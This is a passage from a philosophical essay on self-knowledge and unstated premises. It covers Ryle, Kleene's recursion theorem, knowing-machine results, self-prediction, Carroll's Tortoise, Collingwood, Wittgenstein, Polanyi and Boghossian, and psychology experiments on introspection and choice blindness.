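Ryle claimed that his account did away with privileged access, by which he meant special faculties for inspecting one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* stresses that he accepted the privacy of dreams and silent speech. If the man says "Typical!" only in his head, nobody else can report it. Ryle held that this gives the man more data about himself rather than a different way of knowing. But a friend who had watched everything the man did that evening would still lack this data,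 and the man did not get it by watching his own behavior. Ryle's account therefore still needs privileged access in this modest sense.

Ryle also explained how people know what they are doing while they are doing it. A gardener who spends the afternoon expecting rain leaves the watering can in the shed and keeps his coat within reach, without having to keep telling himself that it will rain. Ryle's account can be applied to Sartre's example of the man counting cigarettes. The man is ready to say "ten" after "nine", and to answer if somebody asks, so he would need no second act of watching himself count. Someone who suddenly sees the answer to an anagram was not ready for it in this way, and often cannot say how he got it.

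### The singing-master, the reviewer and the diarist

Ryle begins his discussion of the "I" with a child who knows his name, his age and where he lives, but still wonders what he is. The child feels that "I" stands for something beyond these facts, but whenever he tries to catch it, it has already moved, like the shadow of his head when he tries to jump on it.

To explain this, Ryle introduced *higher order* acts, which concern other acts. Blackmailing a deserter is of a higher order than deserting, and reviewing a book is of a higher order than writing it. Children first learn to tease, scold and question other people, and later learn to do the same to themselves. When a boy laughs at his own clumsiness, his laughter is of a higher order than the clumsy act. Ryle held that a higher order act can never be the act it concerns. The boy can go on to reproach himself for laughing, but the reproach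 does not cover itself either.

Ryle imagined a singing-master who corrects a pupil by repeating, in exaggerated form, each word the pupil sings. One day the master decides to treat his own singing the same way, including his parodies. He sings the first word of a song and parodies it, but then he has to parody the parody, and so on, so he never reaches the second word. However fast he goes, there is always one sound he hasn't yet mimicked, although he mimics each one in turn.

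Reviewers are in the same position. One may review a book, a second may criticize the review, and a third may criticize that criticism. Any review can be reviewed, but the latest one is always still unreviewed. Similarly, a diarist who wants to record everything he does must record writing today's entry, and he can do that only in another entry.

Ryle is making two claims about acts, and they are easy to confuse:

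- For every act, there can be a later act that describes it.
- No act describes every act.

These two claims are compatible, just as every whole number has a larger one although no whole number is larger than all of them. In symbols, with D(*y*, *x*) for "*y* describes *x*", the first claim has the form ∀*x*∃*y* D(*y*, *x*), with "can" understood, and the second denies ∃*y*∀*x* D(*y*, *x*). The "can" is needed because some entries in a diary may never be described. A diarist who dies tonight leaves a last entry whose writing he never recorded, though his biographer could still describe it.

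People who believe in a hidden self may be reversing the order in a similar way. They notice that at every moment some act of theirs is still undescribed, and they conclude that some part of them is undescribed at every moment. This is like concluding that the same person is always the last to leave the office because somebody is last each evening. A person doesn't notice the comment she makes at noon as she makes it, but she can notice it a minute later, when a different comment escapes her. So although she is always slightly behind, nothing in her stays permanently out of reach.

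This would explain why "I" seems stranger than "you". I could in principle describe all of your acts, or all of mine up to yesterday, but my description of what I am doing now leaves out the act of describing. The Encyclopedia sums up Ryle's view by comparing "I" with "now", which does not name an elusive Present.

A follower of Kant could object that a later comment describes an earlier act but not the thinker who performs both. Ryle would answer that the thinker is the person, whom anybody can describe. That reply answers a philosopher who believes in an extra thing behind the acts, but it doesn't address Kant's narrower point that whoever makes the next comment must again combine several thoughts in one consciousness.

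The lag is also a poor guide to implicit premises. Ryle's argument is about acts, which are over by the time the next comment comes, but a belief or habit can shape that comment too. Suppose the man reviews his reasoning and thinks, "I was right to worry, because she would have called back if she weren't angry." He is describing his earlier thought, but he is still assuming that her silence means anger. If a series of reviewers shared an assumption, each could criticize the one before without mentioning that assumption. Ryle insisted that reports on oneself can be as careless and biased as reports on other people.

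### Descriptions that include themselves

Ryle supported his premise that no act can be its own object by remarking that a finger cannot point at itself and a missile cannot be its own target. The premise is true of the singing-master, since a parody has to come after the sound it exaggerates, but not of descriptions. "This sentence has five words" describes itself correctly. Richman observes in *On the self-reference of a meaning-theory* that some self-referential sentences have nothing logically wrong with them, so self-reference cannot be what makes a sentence like "This sentence is false" paradoxical. Even Ryle's diarist can record the writing of an entry in the entry itself, by writing "I am writing this entry in bed."

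Ryle could reply that such a record leaves almost everything out. A complete one might seem impossible, because an entry that quoted itself in full would have to contain the quotation, and a quotation of the quotation, and so on. There is a way around this:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

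Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the entire instruction. The quoted phrase does not have to contain the whole text, because the reader writes it twice, first as the command and then as the quotation.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind, known as the recursion theorem. It implies that whatever a programmer would like a program to do with its own code, she can write one that obtains its complete code and then does it. Suppose that she wants a text that gives its own length:

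> Count the words in the following phrase and double the number: "Count the words in the following phrase and double the number:"

The phrase has 11 words, so the answer is 22, which is the number of words in the whole instruction.

These texts describe themselves correctly because somebody built them to, and obeying them involves no self-inspection. If a printer's error changed the first "Write" in the earlier instruction to "Copy", a reader who obeyed it would still produce the old wording, and the description would be wrong. A program that read its own code from memory would print the changed word.

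Code also differs from the acts Ryle had in mind because it is a fixed text, while acts take time. If a program uses no randomness, its code and input determine everything it will do, including printing the code. But finding out what it will do at its thousandth step generally requires working through the earlier steps. A program may therefore have a complete description of itself without having worked out everything that follows from it.

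Ryle was wrong that a description can never cover itself. His argument against the hidden self still holds, because it requires only that anything left undescribed can be described later.

### What a machine can know about itself

A thinker that has its own complete code can still lack some kinds of self-knowledge. Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2018) studies an idealized *knowing machine*, which lists sentences about whole numbers and about its own knowledge. Here, "knowing" a sentence means only that it is on the list. The machine knows basic logic and arithmetic. If it knows "if *p*, then *q*" and also knows *p*, it knows *q*. Every sentence on its list is true.

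We can then ask whether the machine also knows either of these things about itself:

- **Its code.** It knows, for one particular program *e*, that it knows a sentence exactly when *e* lists that sentence.
- **Its truthfulness.** For every sentence *p*, it knows "if I know *p*, then *p* is true".

The logician William Reinhardt proved in 1986 that no such machine can know both. Alexander's short version of the proof uses a method of Kurt Gödel's to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when program *e* never lists G. A machine that knew both its code and its truthfulness could reason as follows:

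1. G is true exactly when I do not know G.
2. Suppose that G is false. Then I know G.
3. Whatever I know is true, so G is true after all, which contradicts the supposition.
4. Therefore G is true.

The machine has now derived G from things it knows, so it knows G, and program *e* lists G. But if *e* lists G, then G is false, which contradicts the assumption that the machine knows only truths.

The first step requires a machine to know its own code, and the third requires it to know that it is truthful. Logicians have shown that a machine can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, without knowing which. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs the opposite case. He starts with a set of axioms that includes the statement "my code is number *n*", and considers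 the program that lists all their consequences. Kleene's theorem guarantees that the statement is true for some value of *n*. The resulting machine knows its own code but does not know that it is truthful, even though everything it knows is true.

The word "know" can make these results sound more relevant to people than they are. By definition, whatever a person knows is true. For the machine, the same claim means that no error will ever get onto its list. The equivalent for a person would be a guarantee that none of their settled convictions is mistaken, which few people would claim to have.

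Still, Alexander's machine counts against the idea that every thinker must have premises it can never identify, because the machine has an exact specification of everything it knows. But many different programs can produce the same list of what it knows. This makes no difference in Alexander's theory, where a machine is its list, but for a person or a real computer it would matter which program produced the list. Ennis's distinction applies here, because a premise that would yield a conclusion may not be the one that somebody used.

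Another machine can provide the guarantee that the first one lacks. Alexander describes ranked families of machines in which each machine knows every member's exact code and knows that all those ranked below it are truthful. The machines resemble Ryle's reviewers, since a higher-ranked one can vouch for a lower one. But Alexander shows that no such family exists if the ranking goes down forever, at least when the machines also know some elementary facts about infinite orderings.

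### Predicting one's own next thought

Ryle used the lag to explain why people find it hard to believe that their own next move is already fixed, though they can easily believe this about someone else. Predicting is an act, and he held that a person cannot take that act into account while performing it. If predicting affects what she does next, her prediction has left out something relevant. Other people may be able to predict what she will do, and she may be able to explain it afterwards, but Ryle thought nobody could prepare for their own next thought.

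This is too strong, even on Ryle's own account of reasoning, which says people are ready for the steps they are about to take. Someone reciting the seven times table is prepared to think "twenty-eight" after "twenty-one". People can also predict many of their actions by deciding what to do. Kleene's theorem shows that a predictor can take its own predicting into account, at least if it is a program. The difficulty arises when a prediction changes what it predicts.

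Karl Popper examined such cases in 1950. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper imagined a physical predictor, such as a calculating machine, equipped with the laws of nature and the state of some other system. Once that system receives information about the predictor, its behavior depends partly on what the predictor does. To forecast the system, the predictor would then have to forecast itself. Popper thought that both physics and logic prevented this, and he based the logical argument on Gödel's work.

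Takács gives an example of a prediction that defeats itself. A superintelligent computer has to press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to announce whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. A circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the bulb of the other color. Even if the computer knows every law of physics and every detail of the circuit, its announcement will be wrong.

The computer may still be able to predict which bulb will light. If it has selected the blue button, it can calculate that the red bulb will light. It can't announce this, because it would have to press the red button, which would light the blue bulb. A bystander who knew which button the computer would press could write "red" on a piece of paper, keep it hidden and be right.

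A program written to contradict a prediction of its own output has a different problem. Suppose it obtains its own code, runs a copy to find out whether it will print "red" or "blue", and then prints the other word. The copy must first run another copy, which must do the same, so the program never prints anything. An outsider can quickly work this out by reasoning about the code.

Takács takes the paradox to refute scientific determinism, which on Takács's definition requires that science could in principle predict every event. Rummens and Cuypers call a related condition *embedded predictability*, in which something inside a universe can predict all of that universe's future events, and they distinguish it from determinism. According to Takács, they argue that a predictor outside the universe would escape the paradox because it would not have to reveal its forecast. Their distinction seems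 right, since the circuit with the bulbs is deterministic, with the blue button always lighting the red bulb.

In lectures and papers that began in 1957, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay asked what happens when a person *believes* a prediction. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and correctly works out that she will choose soup for lunch. If she hears this and believes it, her brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes it. The scientist might allow for this change and find a prediction that would be accurate if she believed it. But its accuracy would then depend on her believing it, so she would not have to accept it as already settled. MacKay concluded that her choice remains open *for her* until she makes it, even if the scientist can predict it without telling her.

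The scientist's silent prediction may still be true of her. "She has no opinion about lunch" can also be true, although her believing it would make it false. MacKay's argument therefore limits which truths about herself she can use while deciding, but it does not show that no truths about her exist. Ryle similarly thought that what people cannot foresee in themselves might be plain to someone else.

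A prediction may also depend on a premise that the person has never noticed. If a manager usually prefers whichever candidate she meets in the morning, a colleague who has seen her do it can predict her next choice from the interview schedule. She could make the same prediction if she knew about this preference, but knowing about it might change it.

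## Premises that reasoning uses without stating, 1895 to 1969

A manager who tends to prefer the candidate she meets first could learn this from an old interview schedule and allow for it. But she also relies on rules of inference, and she can't turn all of these into premises, however well she knows herself. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed why in 1895. Later philosophers disagreed about what underlies people's stated premises and how anyone finds it.

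### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles sit down on the Tortoise's back after their race and take out a notebook. The Tortoise dictates a piece of reasoning from the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which shows how to construct a triangle with three equal sides:

- **A.** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
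- **Z.** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another conditional, whose truth someone might fail to see, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he has to add E. Months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps.

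If C₁ is the first added premise, every later one has the form

> Cₙ₊₁: if A, B, C₁, …, Cₙ are all true, then Z is true.

The premises Achilles adds are all true, but none brings him closer to Z. A and B were already enough to prove it. The Tortoise won't draw the conclusion, and Achilles can't make up for that by getting him to agree to another premise.

Carroll did not state a moral for the dialogue. In their introduction to it, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody replied to it in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before.

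Anyone can write down a rule of inference as a premise, but no argument can include all the rules it uses among its premises. Some logic textbooks present a system with many axioms and a single rule, *modus ponens*, which allows a reasoner to infer "*q*" from "*p*" and "if *p*, then *q*". A logician can add the axiom "if *p*, and if *p* then *q*, then *q*" to express this rule, but she needs *modus ponens* to get anything out of the new axiom. If she deletes the rule, she can prove nothing except the axioms. Other textbooks have several rules and no axioms, so logicians have some choice about what to treat as a rule, but they always need at least one.

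The man whose sister does not answer can therefore write down "silence from someone who could answer is a sign of anger" and ask whether he believes it. While he does so, he uses other rules, which he can examine later. Like Ryle's diarist, he always leaves something out, but it need not be the same thing each time.

### Ryle's pupil

Ryle took Carroll's puzzle further in a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946). He describes a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that one follows from the other. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this along with the premises but still can't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle argues that the teacher keeps giving the pupil facts when what he lacks is a skill.

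Ryle argued against the theory that people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule and then apply it. People can consider rules stupidly, by picking the wrong one or misapplying the right one. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another, and nobody could begin. Ryle compared this to a world in which people can get money only by borrowing it and nobody has any to lend. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives an everyday example. Someone who follows instructions for putting in a screw has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that skill also required instructions, the skill of following them would require further instructions.

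Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason in accordance with it. Before Aristotle, people could already argue well, and logicians worked out their formulas from such arguments. Ryle compared rules to spectacles, which we look through rather than at. He dismissed as a "shuffle" the suggestion that an untaught reasoner knows the formulas *implicitly*, because someone could have implicit knowledge, like explicit knowledge, and still fail to use it. Yet he did not think the rules were hidden, since he held that it is always possible in principle to say why a skilled person tends to succeed.

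Ryle's regress refutes the theory that every intelligent act begins with consulting a rule, but it doesn't show that nothing in the mind encodes the rule. A pocket calculator adds correctly because of how its circuits are arranged, without looking up how to add. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, similarly attribute people's basic inferences to rules built into the architecture of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* objects that such hidden mechanisms leave a person's success mysterious, since we can still ask what makes the mechanisms operate correctly. Engineers designed the calculator to work correctly, and evolution and training might explain why people's mechanisms do. Either answer stops the regress, but only by giving up the idea Ryle opposed, that success always comes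 from understanding a rule.

### Collingwood's absolute presuppositions

While Carroll and Ryle were concerned with rules, the Oxford philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood was concerned with assumptions about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood*, he proposed in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that metaphysics should stop studying being and study the *absolute presuppositions* that govern different kinds of inquiry.

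Collingwood held that every statement answers a question and that every question presupposes something. A surveyor who asks how long a wall is presupposes that her tape measure is accurate. This is a *relative* presupposition, because she can also ask whether the tape is accurate and check it against another. A doctor who asks what caused a fever presupposes that fevers have causes. If he never treats this as a question to answer in his work, it is an *absolute* presupposition. Collingwood expected such a doctor to be irritated if someone asked him to prove it.

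Collingwood thought that only answers to questions can be true or false, so he did not regard an absolute presupposition as a true or false belief. Scholars still argue about what it is, and *Collingwood's Absolute Presuppositions and their Non-propositionality* disputes Michael Beaney's account of its content. The doctor can't doubt his absolute presupposition as a doctor, because he has no medical test for it. Collingwood argued that the doctor can't find it by introspection either, since introspection only brings into focus what a person is already aware of. A historian can find it by studying the questions that doctors ask and working out what doctors take for granted in asking them.

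Corfield's notes on *An Essay on Metaphysics* list three case studies from the book, one of which is causation. Collingwood claimed that Newton's followers presupposed that *some* events have causes, that Kant's contemporaries presupposed that *all* do, and that the physicists of his own day had given up the idea. The history is rough, but it shows how the method works. Someone who reads only one of these groups may not notice that it presupposes anything about causes. The example also makes it harder to accept that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false. Quantum physicists have used evidence to argue about whether every event has a cause, so what one inquiry takes for granted may be an open question in another.

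### Wittgenstein's hinges

In the last year and a half of his life, Wittgenstein wrote the notes that his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He was responding to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had claimed to *know* that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before he was born. Wittgenstein agreed that these claims were certain but thought "know" was the wrong word, since Moore could offer no evidence more certain than the claims themselves. He compared them to hinges, which have to stay put if a door is to turn. A chemist testing a white powder may doubt that it is salt, but if she also doubted that the test tube existed, she would no longer be testing anything.

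Wittgenstein did not settle whether a hinge is a belief. He called hinges propositions, but he also wrote that our way of acting lies at the bottom. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock develops this second idea, holding that hinge certainty is a way of acting and not a belief in a proposition. On her reading, the man's certainty that his sister exists consists in things like dialing her number. Other philosophers think he does believe she exists, though without grounds.

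Whether people can doubt a hinge, a certainty that their other thoughts rely on, depends on what else they hold fixed. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compared these certainties to a riverbed that guides the water but slowly shifts, so a proposition people once used to test others may later need testing. One of his examples was that nobody had ever been on the moon, since the physics of his day seemed to rule out getting there. Astronauts first walked on it in 1969, the year the book came out. He thought people discover such certainties afterwards, from what their other thoughts rely on, much as they can find the axis of a spinning body by watching it turn.

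### Polanyi's tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known account of what people know but cannot put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that we attend *from* some things *to* others. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail. She feels the handle against her palm and uses that feeling to guide the hammer, but does not attend to it. If a pianist shifts his attention from the music to his fingers, he may have to stop playing.

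Polanyi's clearest example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and the curve helps keep him up. If he leans at an angle θ while riding at speed *v* around a curve of radius *r*, he is balanced when tan θ = *v*²/*gr*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Rearranged, this gives

> 1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

For the same lean, a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists roughly follow this rule, but hardly any of them know it, and learning it would not help a beginner stay upright.

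The cyclist has no belief about the formula, so he can't doubt it, though he could doubt a physicist who told him about it. Somebody discovers it by studying his riding. The feeling of the hammer's handle is easier to find, because the carpenter only has to attend to it, but then she no longer relies on it in the same way. Polanyi thought this disruption was usually temporary, and that a pianist who has studied his fingering can go back to the music and play better. He also thought that scientists rely on many of their beliefs as the carpenter relies on the handle, and that nobody could make all such knowledge explicit.

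### Whether anyone can observe them

A thinker may be able to observe its deepest premises indirectly. Bartlett (1992), in *The Role of Reflexivity in Understanding Human Understanding*, writes that an indirect method often reveals the limits of our understanding with little effort, although we always carry those limits with us and can never glimpse what lies beyond them. One can apply a claim to itself. For example, philosophers who held that every meaningful statement is verifiable had to say how anyone could verify that claim. If they could not, they had been relying on some other standard of meaning.

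Formal logic has exposed an unstated premise in the proposition that Carroll's Tortoise admired. To build a triangle on a line, Euclid draws a circle around each end that passes through the other end, and puts the third corner where the circles cross. None of his axioms guarantees that the circles cross. If the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), they cross at (½, √3/2) and at its mirror image below the line. But √3/2 is irrational, so the circles would not meet in a plane that contained only points with rational coordinates. Most readers had accepted the step for some two thousand years, probably because they could see the crossing in the diagram. Late nineteenth-century geometers, who wanted proofs that did not depend on diagrams, stated the missing assumption.

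Outsiders can also see what a group takes for granted. In 1937 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. If two answers conflicted, they might conclude that the poison was bad or that somebody had broken a taboo. Evans-Pritchard thought they reasoned very well from their beliefs but could not easily reason against them. Polanyi used this case to show how a system of implicit beliefs can survive one objection after another. As a visitor, Evans-Pritchard could still say what the beliefs were, though he also ran his own household by the oracles while he lived there and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

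A result that should be impossible sometimes exposes an unstated assumption. In the 1950s physicists found what seemed to be two particles with the same mass and lifetime. They hesitated to call them one particle because the two decayed differently, and no single particle could decay in both ways if the laws of nature treated left and right alike. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the published experiments and found that none had tested this assumption for decays of that kind. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues soon tested it with radioactive cobalt and found that it was false.

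The geometers, Evans-Pritchard and Wu all relied on further premises that they did not examine. A defender of the strong claim could point to this, but it supports only the conclusion that nobody can examine every premise at once. The claim would be harder to refute for a premise that all humans share and that never leads them into error. No visitor could notice it and no experiment would go wrong because of it, but for the same reasons we would have little evidence that it existed.

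### Whether a reasoner must see the connection

Even if a reasoner can't list all her premises and rules, it may seem that she must at least see that her premises support her conclusion. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) calls this requirement the *Taking Condition* and says that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. His example is someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, and concludes that the streets are wet. He contrasts this with a depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" always causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, although he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

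It is hard to say what "taking" is. Suppose it is the belief that if the premises are true, the streets are wet. That belief looks like Carroll's C, and treating it as a further premise restarts the regress. Boghossian therefore considered whether taking means following a rule. But to follow the rule "answer every email at once", a person apparently has to notice that an email has arrived and *infer* that she should answer it. If inferring and following a rule each require the other, nobody can do either. He concluded that rule-following is probably something we have to accept without further analysis.

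Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, would instead drop the condition that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. If what she takes to be true is general, such as that conclusions of a certain form follow from premises of a certain form, she has to infer that it applies to the case in front of her. If it concerns only this case, she needs a new taking for every inference she could make, and she seems to need inference to arrive at each one. Some mental steps must therefore be legitimate without any taking, and Wright sees no reason to exclude ordinary inferences. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge can go to the kitchen for those reasons without thinking that they are good reasons, and a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of one. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* likewise allows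 that people treat their premises as support only in the trivial sense that they infer from them.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, kept the condition and answered the regress. He now held that people arrive at their basic takings by intuition, and that a taking can guide thought without a further inference. A tennis player who intends to use her backhand if the ball comes to her left does not have to work out what to do when it does. Takings can also be tacit. A man who has used a phone for years no longer thinks about the steps for unlocking it, but if it fails to unlock, he tries to recall them. This suggests that failure can also bring a premise to light, but the example is a favorable one because the man once learned the steps explicitly. Someone who never learned his rule in words may have nothing to recall, and may make up a rule that fits what he did.

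Boghossian keeps the condition mainly because we hold people responsible for reasoning well or badly, and he thinks we could not do so if conclusions simply appeared in their minds. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, thinks people can be assessed in this way without knowing what they are responding to. In her example, a customer waiting at the post office is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expression, and way of handling the packages, but could not say so. These may be good or poor grounds for the judgment, so Siegel counts the judgment as an inference.

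Boghossian limited his 2012 account to reasoning in which people are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from one belief to another. He could say that the customer is doing something else, so this may be partly a dispute about the word "inference". Either way, her judgment has grounds that she cannot find by reflection. She might learn more about them by watching a recording of the clerk with the sound off to see whether the clerk still seems kind.

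## Experiments on how people explain their own choices, since 1977

Psychologists test how well people can explain their choices by changing one detail of a situation, measuring whether a group's choices change, and asking its members what influenced them. After reviewing many such experiments and adding their own, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people who explain their choices are mostly making plausible guesses. Some later experiments support this view, but others have found people surprisingly accurate.

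### Products and processes

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have direct access to the products of their thinking, such as judgments, feelings and plans, but little or none to the processes that led to them. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can say only that it came to them. One acquaintance of the two psychologists insisted that he knew how, because he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. They replied that he had only named an earlier product, since he still could not say how he had remembered his uncle's name.

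Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that people explain their responses by applying common theories about what causes them, rather than by observing the process. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies had not been there. His answer may well be true, but if they are right, it is true because a common theory about parties happens to fit this one, not because he observed what caused his enjoyment.

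In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that the shoppers may have had a habit of looking at everything before choosing, which favored whatever they saw last. If so, the habit was an implicit premise of their choice.

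In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". When later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such sets, the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

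People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib, and they found the passage as moving as the other students did. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the passage's emotional effect.

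### What observers would have guessed

If people explain themselves with common theories, outsiders who know the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis center. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, showed excellent grades, reported that she had spilled coffee at the interview, or mentioned a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen a file guessed how such details would influence them.

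The table gives the correlations between the average answers. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means one tends to rise as the other falls.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
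| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers accurately reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the real effects. Good grades, for example, are commonly taken as a sign of intelligence. On the other ratings the readers were wrong, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess, which makes this comparison a test for privileged access.

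The shared mistakes are the better evidence. Two students who both get a sum right may have worked it out separately, but if they make the same odd mistake, they probably had a common source. Still, each correlation in the table covers only five details. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so nobody could tell how much the spilled coffee had affected her. If a few women understood their own reactions perfectly, the averages might not show it.

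Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that the review was selective and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted some weaknesses themselves. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The student who said "Tide" because his mother used it may also have been partly right, since a word pair could be one of several causes.

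*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reply, argues instead that the stocking experiment asked people about the causes of their decision process, which introspection isn't supposed to reveal. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and hesitated over the third, yet not know that position affected her choice. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't make her answer to "Why did you choose that one?" any more reliable.

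### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times in each session, he secretly passed over the other photograph instead.

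The participants immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including those who said afterward that they had noticed something brought the total to no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews afterward had ruled out that people noticed the swaps but were afraid to mention them.

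Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations of swapped and real choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some people clearly confabulated, praising a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face. For example, they held a picture of a solemn-looking woman and said they had chosen her for her smile. They had kept some memory of their real choice without noticing the swap.

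In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. But swapping the photographs adds a complication, because it misleads people about what they chose before they explain why. Someone holding the wrong photograph may look at it, find something attractive, and offer that as his reason. He has then answered a question about the past by considering the object in front of him, much as people report their beliefs by considering the world. His answer may accurately describe what he likes about this face, even though it can't explain his earlier choice.

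Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people also confabulate when nobody has tricked them, because their ordinary explanations sound just like the false ones. This similarity shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be false, but not that most such explanations are.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but added an interview after one of the three swapped choices. The interviewer returned the photograph face down and helped the participant recall the moment of choosing, including what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with this help, but without it they did about as badly as in the original experiment. Petitmengin and her colleagues concluded that people usually don't know how they decide but can find out through specific mental acts.

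The interview may have helped participants notice the swap only by having them recall the face they chose before they saw the substitute. Noticing a swap requires remembering the chosen face, but not knowing why one preferred it. The result still shows that people can give better answers than their quick ones.

### Thinking aloud

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave an influential reply to Nisbett and Wilson in the 1980s. They distinguished thinking aloud during a task from explaining it afterward. A woman multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two" as she works, putting into words what she is already attending to. If someone later asks why she split 17 into ten and seven, she may have to invent a reason. Ericsson and Simon thought that many of the questions in the 1977 experiments asked for this kind of later explanation. They wrote, in a passage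 quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, that verbal reports should again become "a rich source of data".

Thinking aloud avoids some errors of memory, and researchers can compare what a person says with how long each step takes and what mistakes she makes. But it mostly records intermediate results. The woman says "sixty" without saying how she knew that six tens are sixty, so Nisbett and Wilson could accept her report. A shopper who thought aloud would probably not mention position either, because she never considered it as a reason.

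### Weights that people report correctly

Many choices depend on things people pay attention to, such as the size and price of a home. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured how well people know what mattered to them in such choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or between two movies, with a table listing nine attributes of each option. Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

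The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had actually counted. On the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight *w*, multiplies it by the option's score *x* on that attribute, and adds up the results:

> value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

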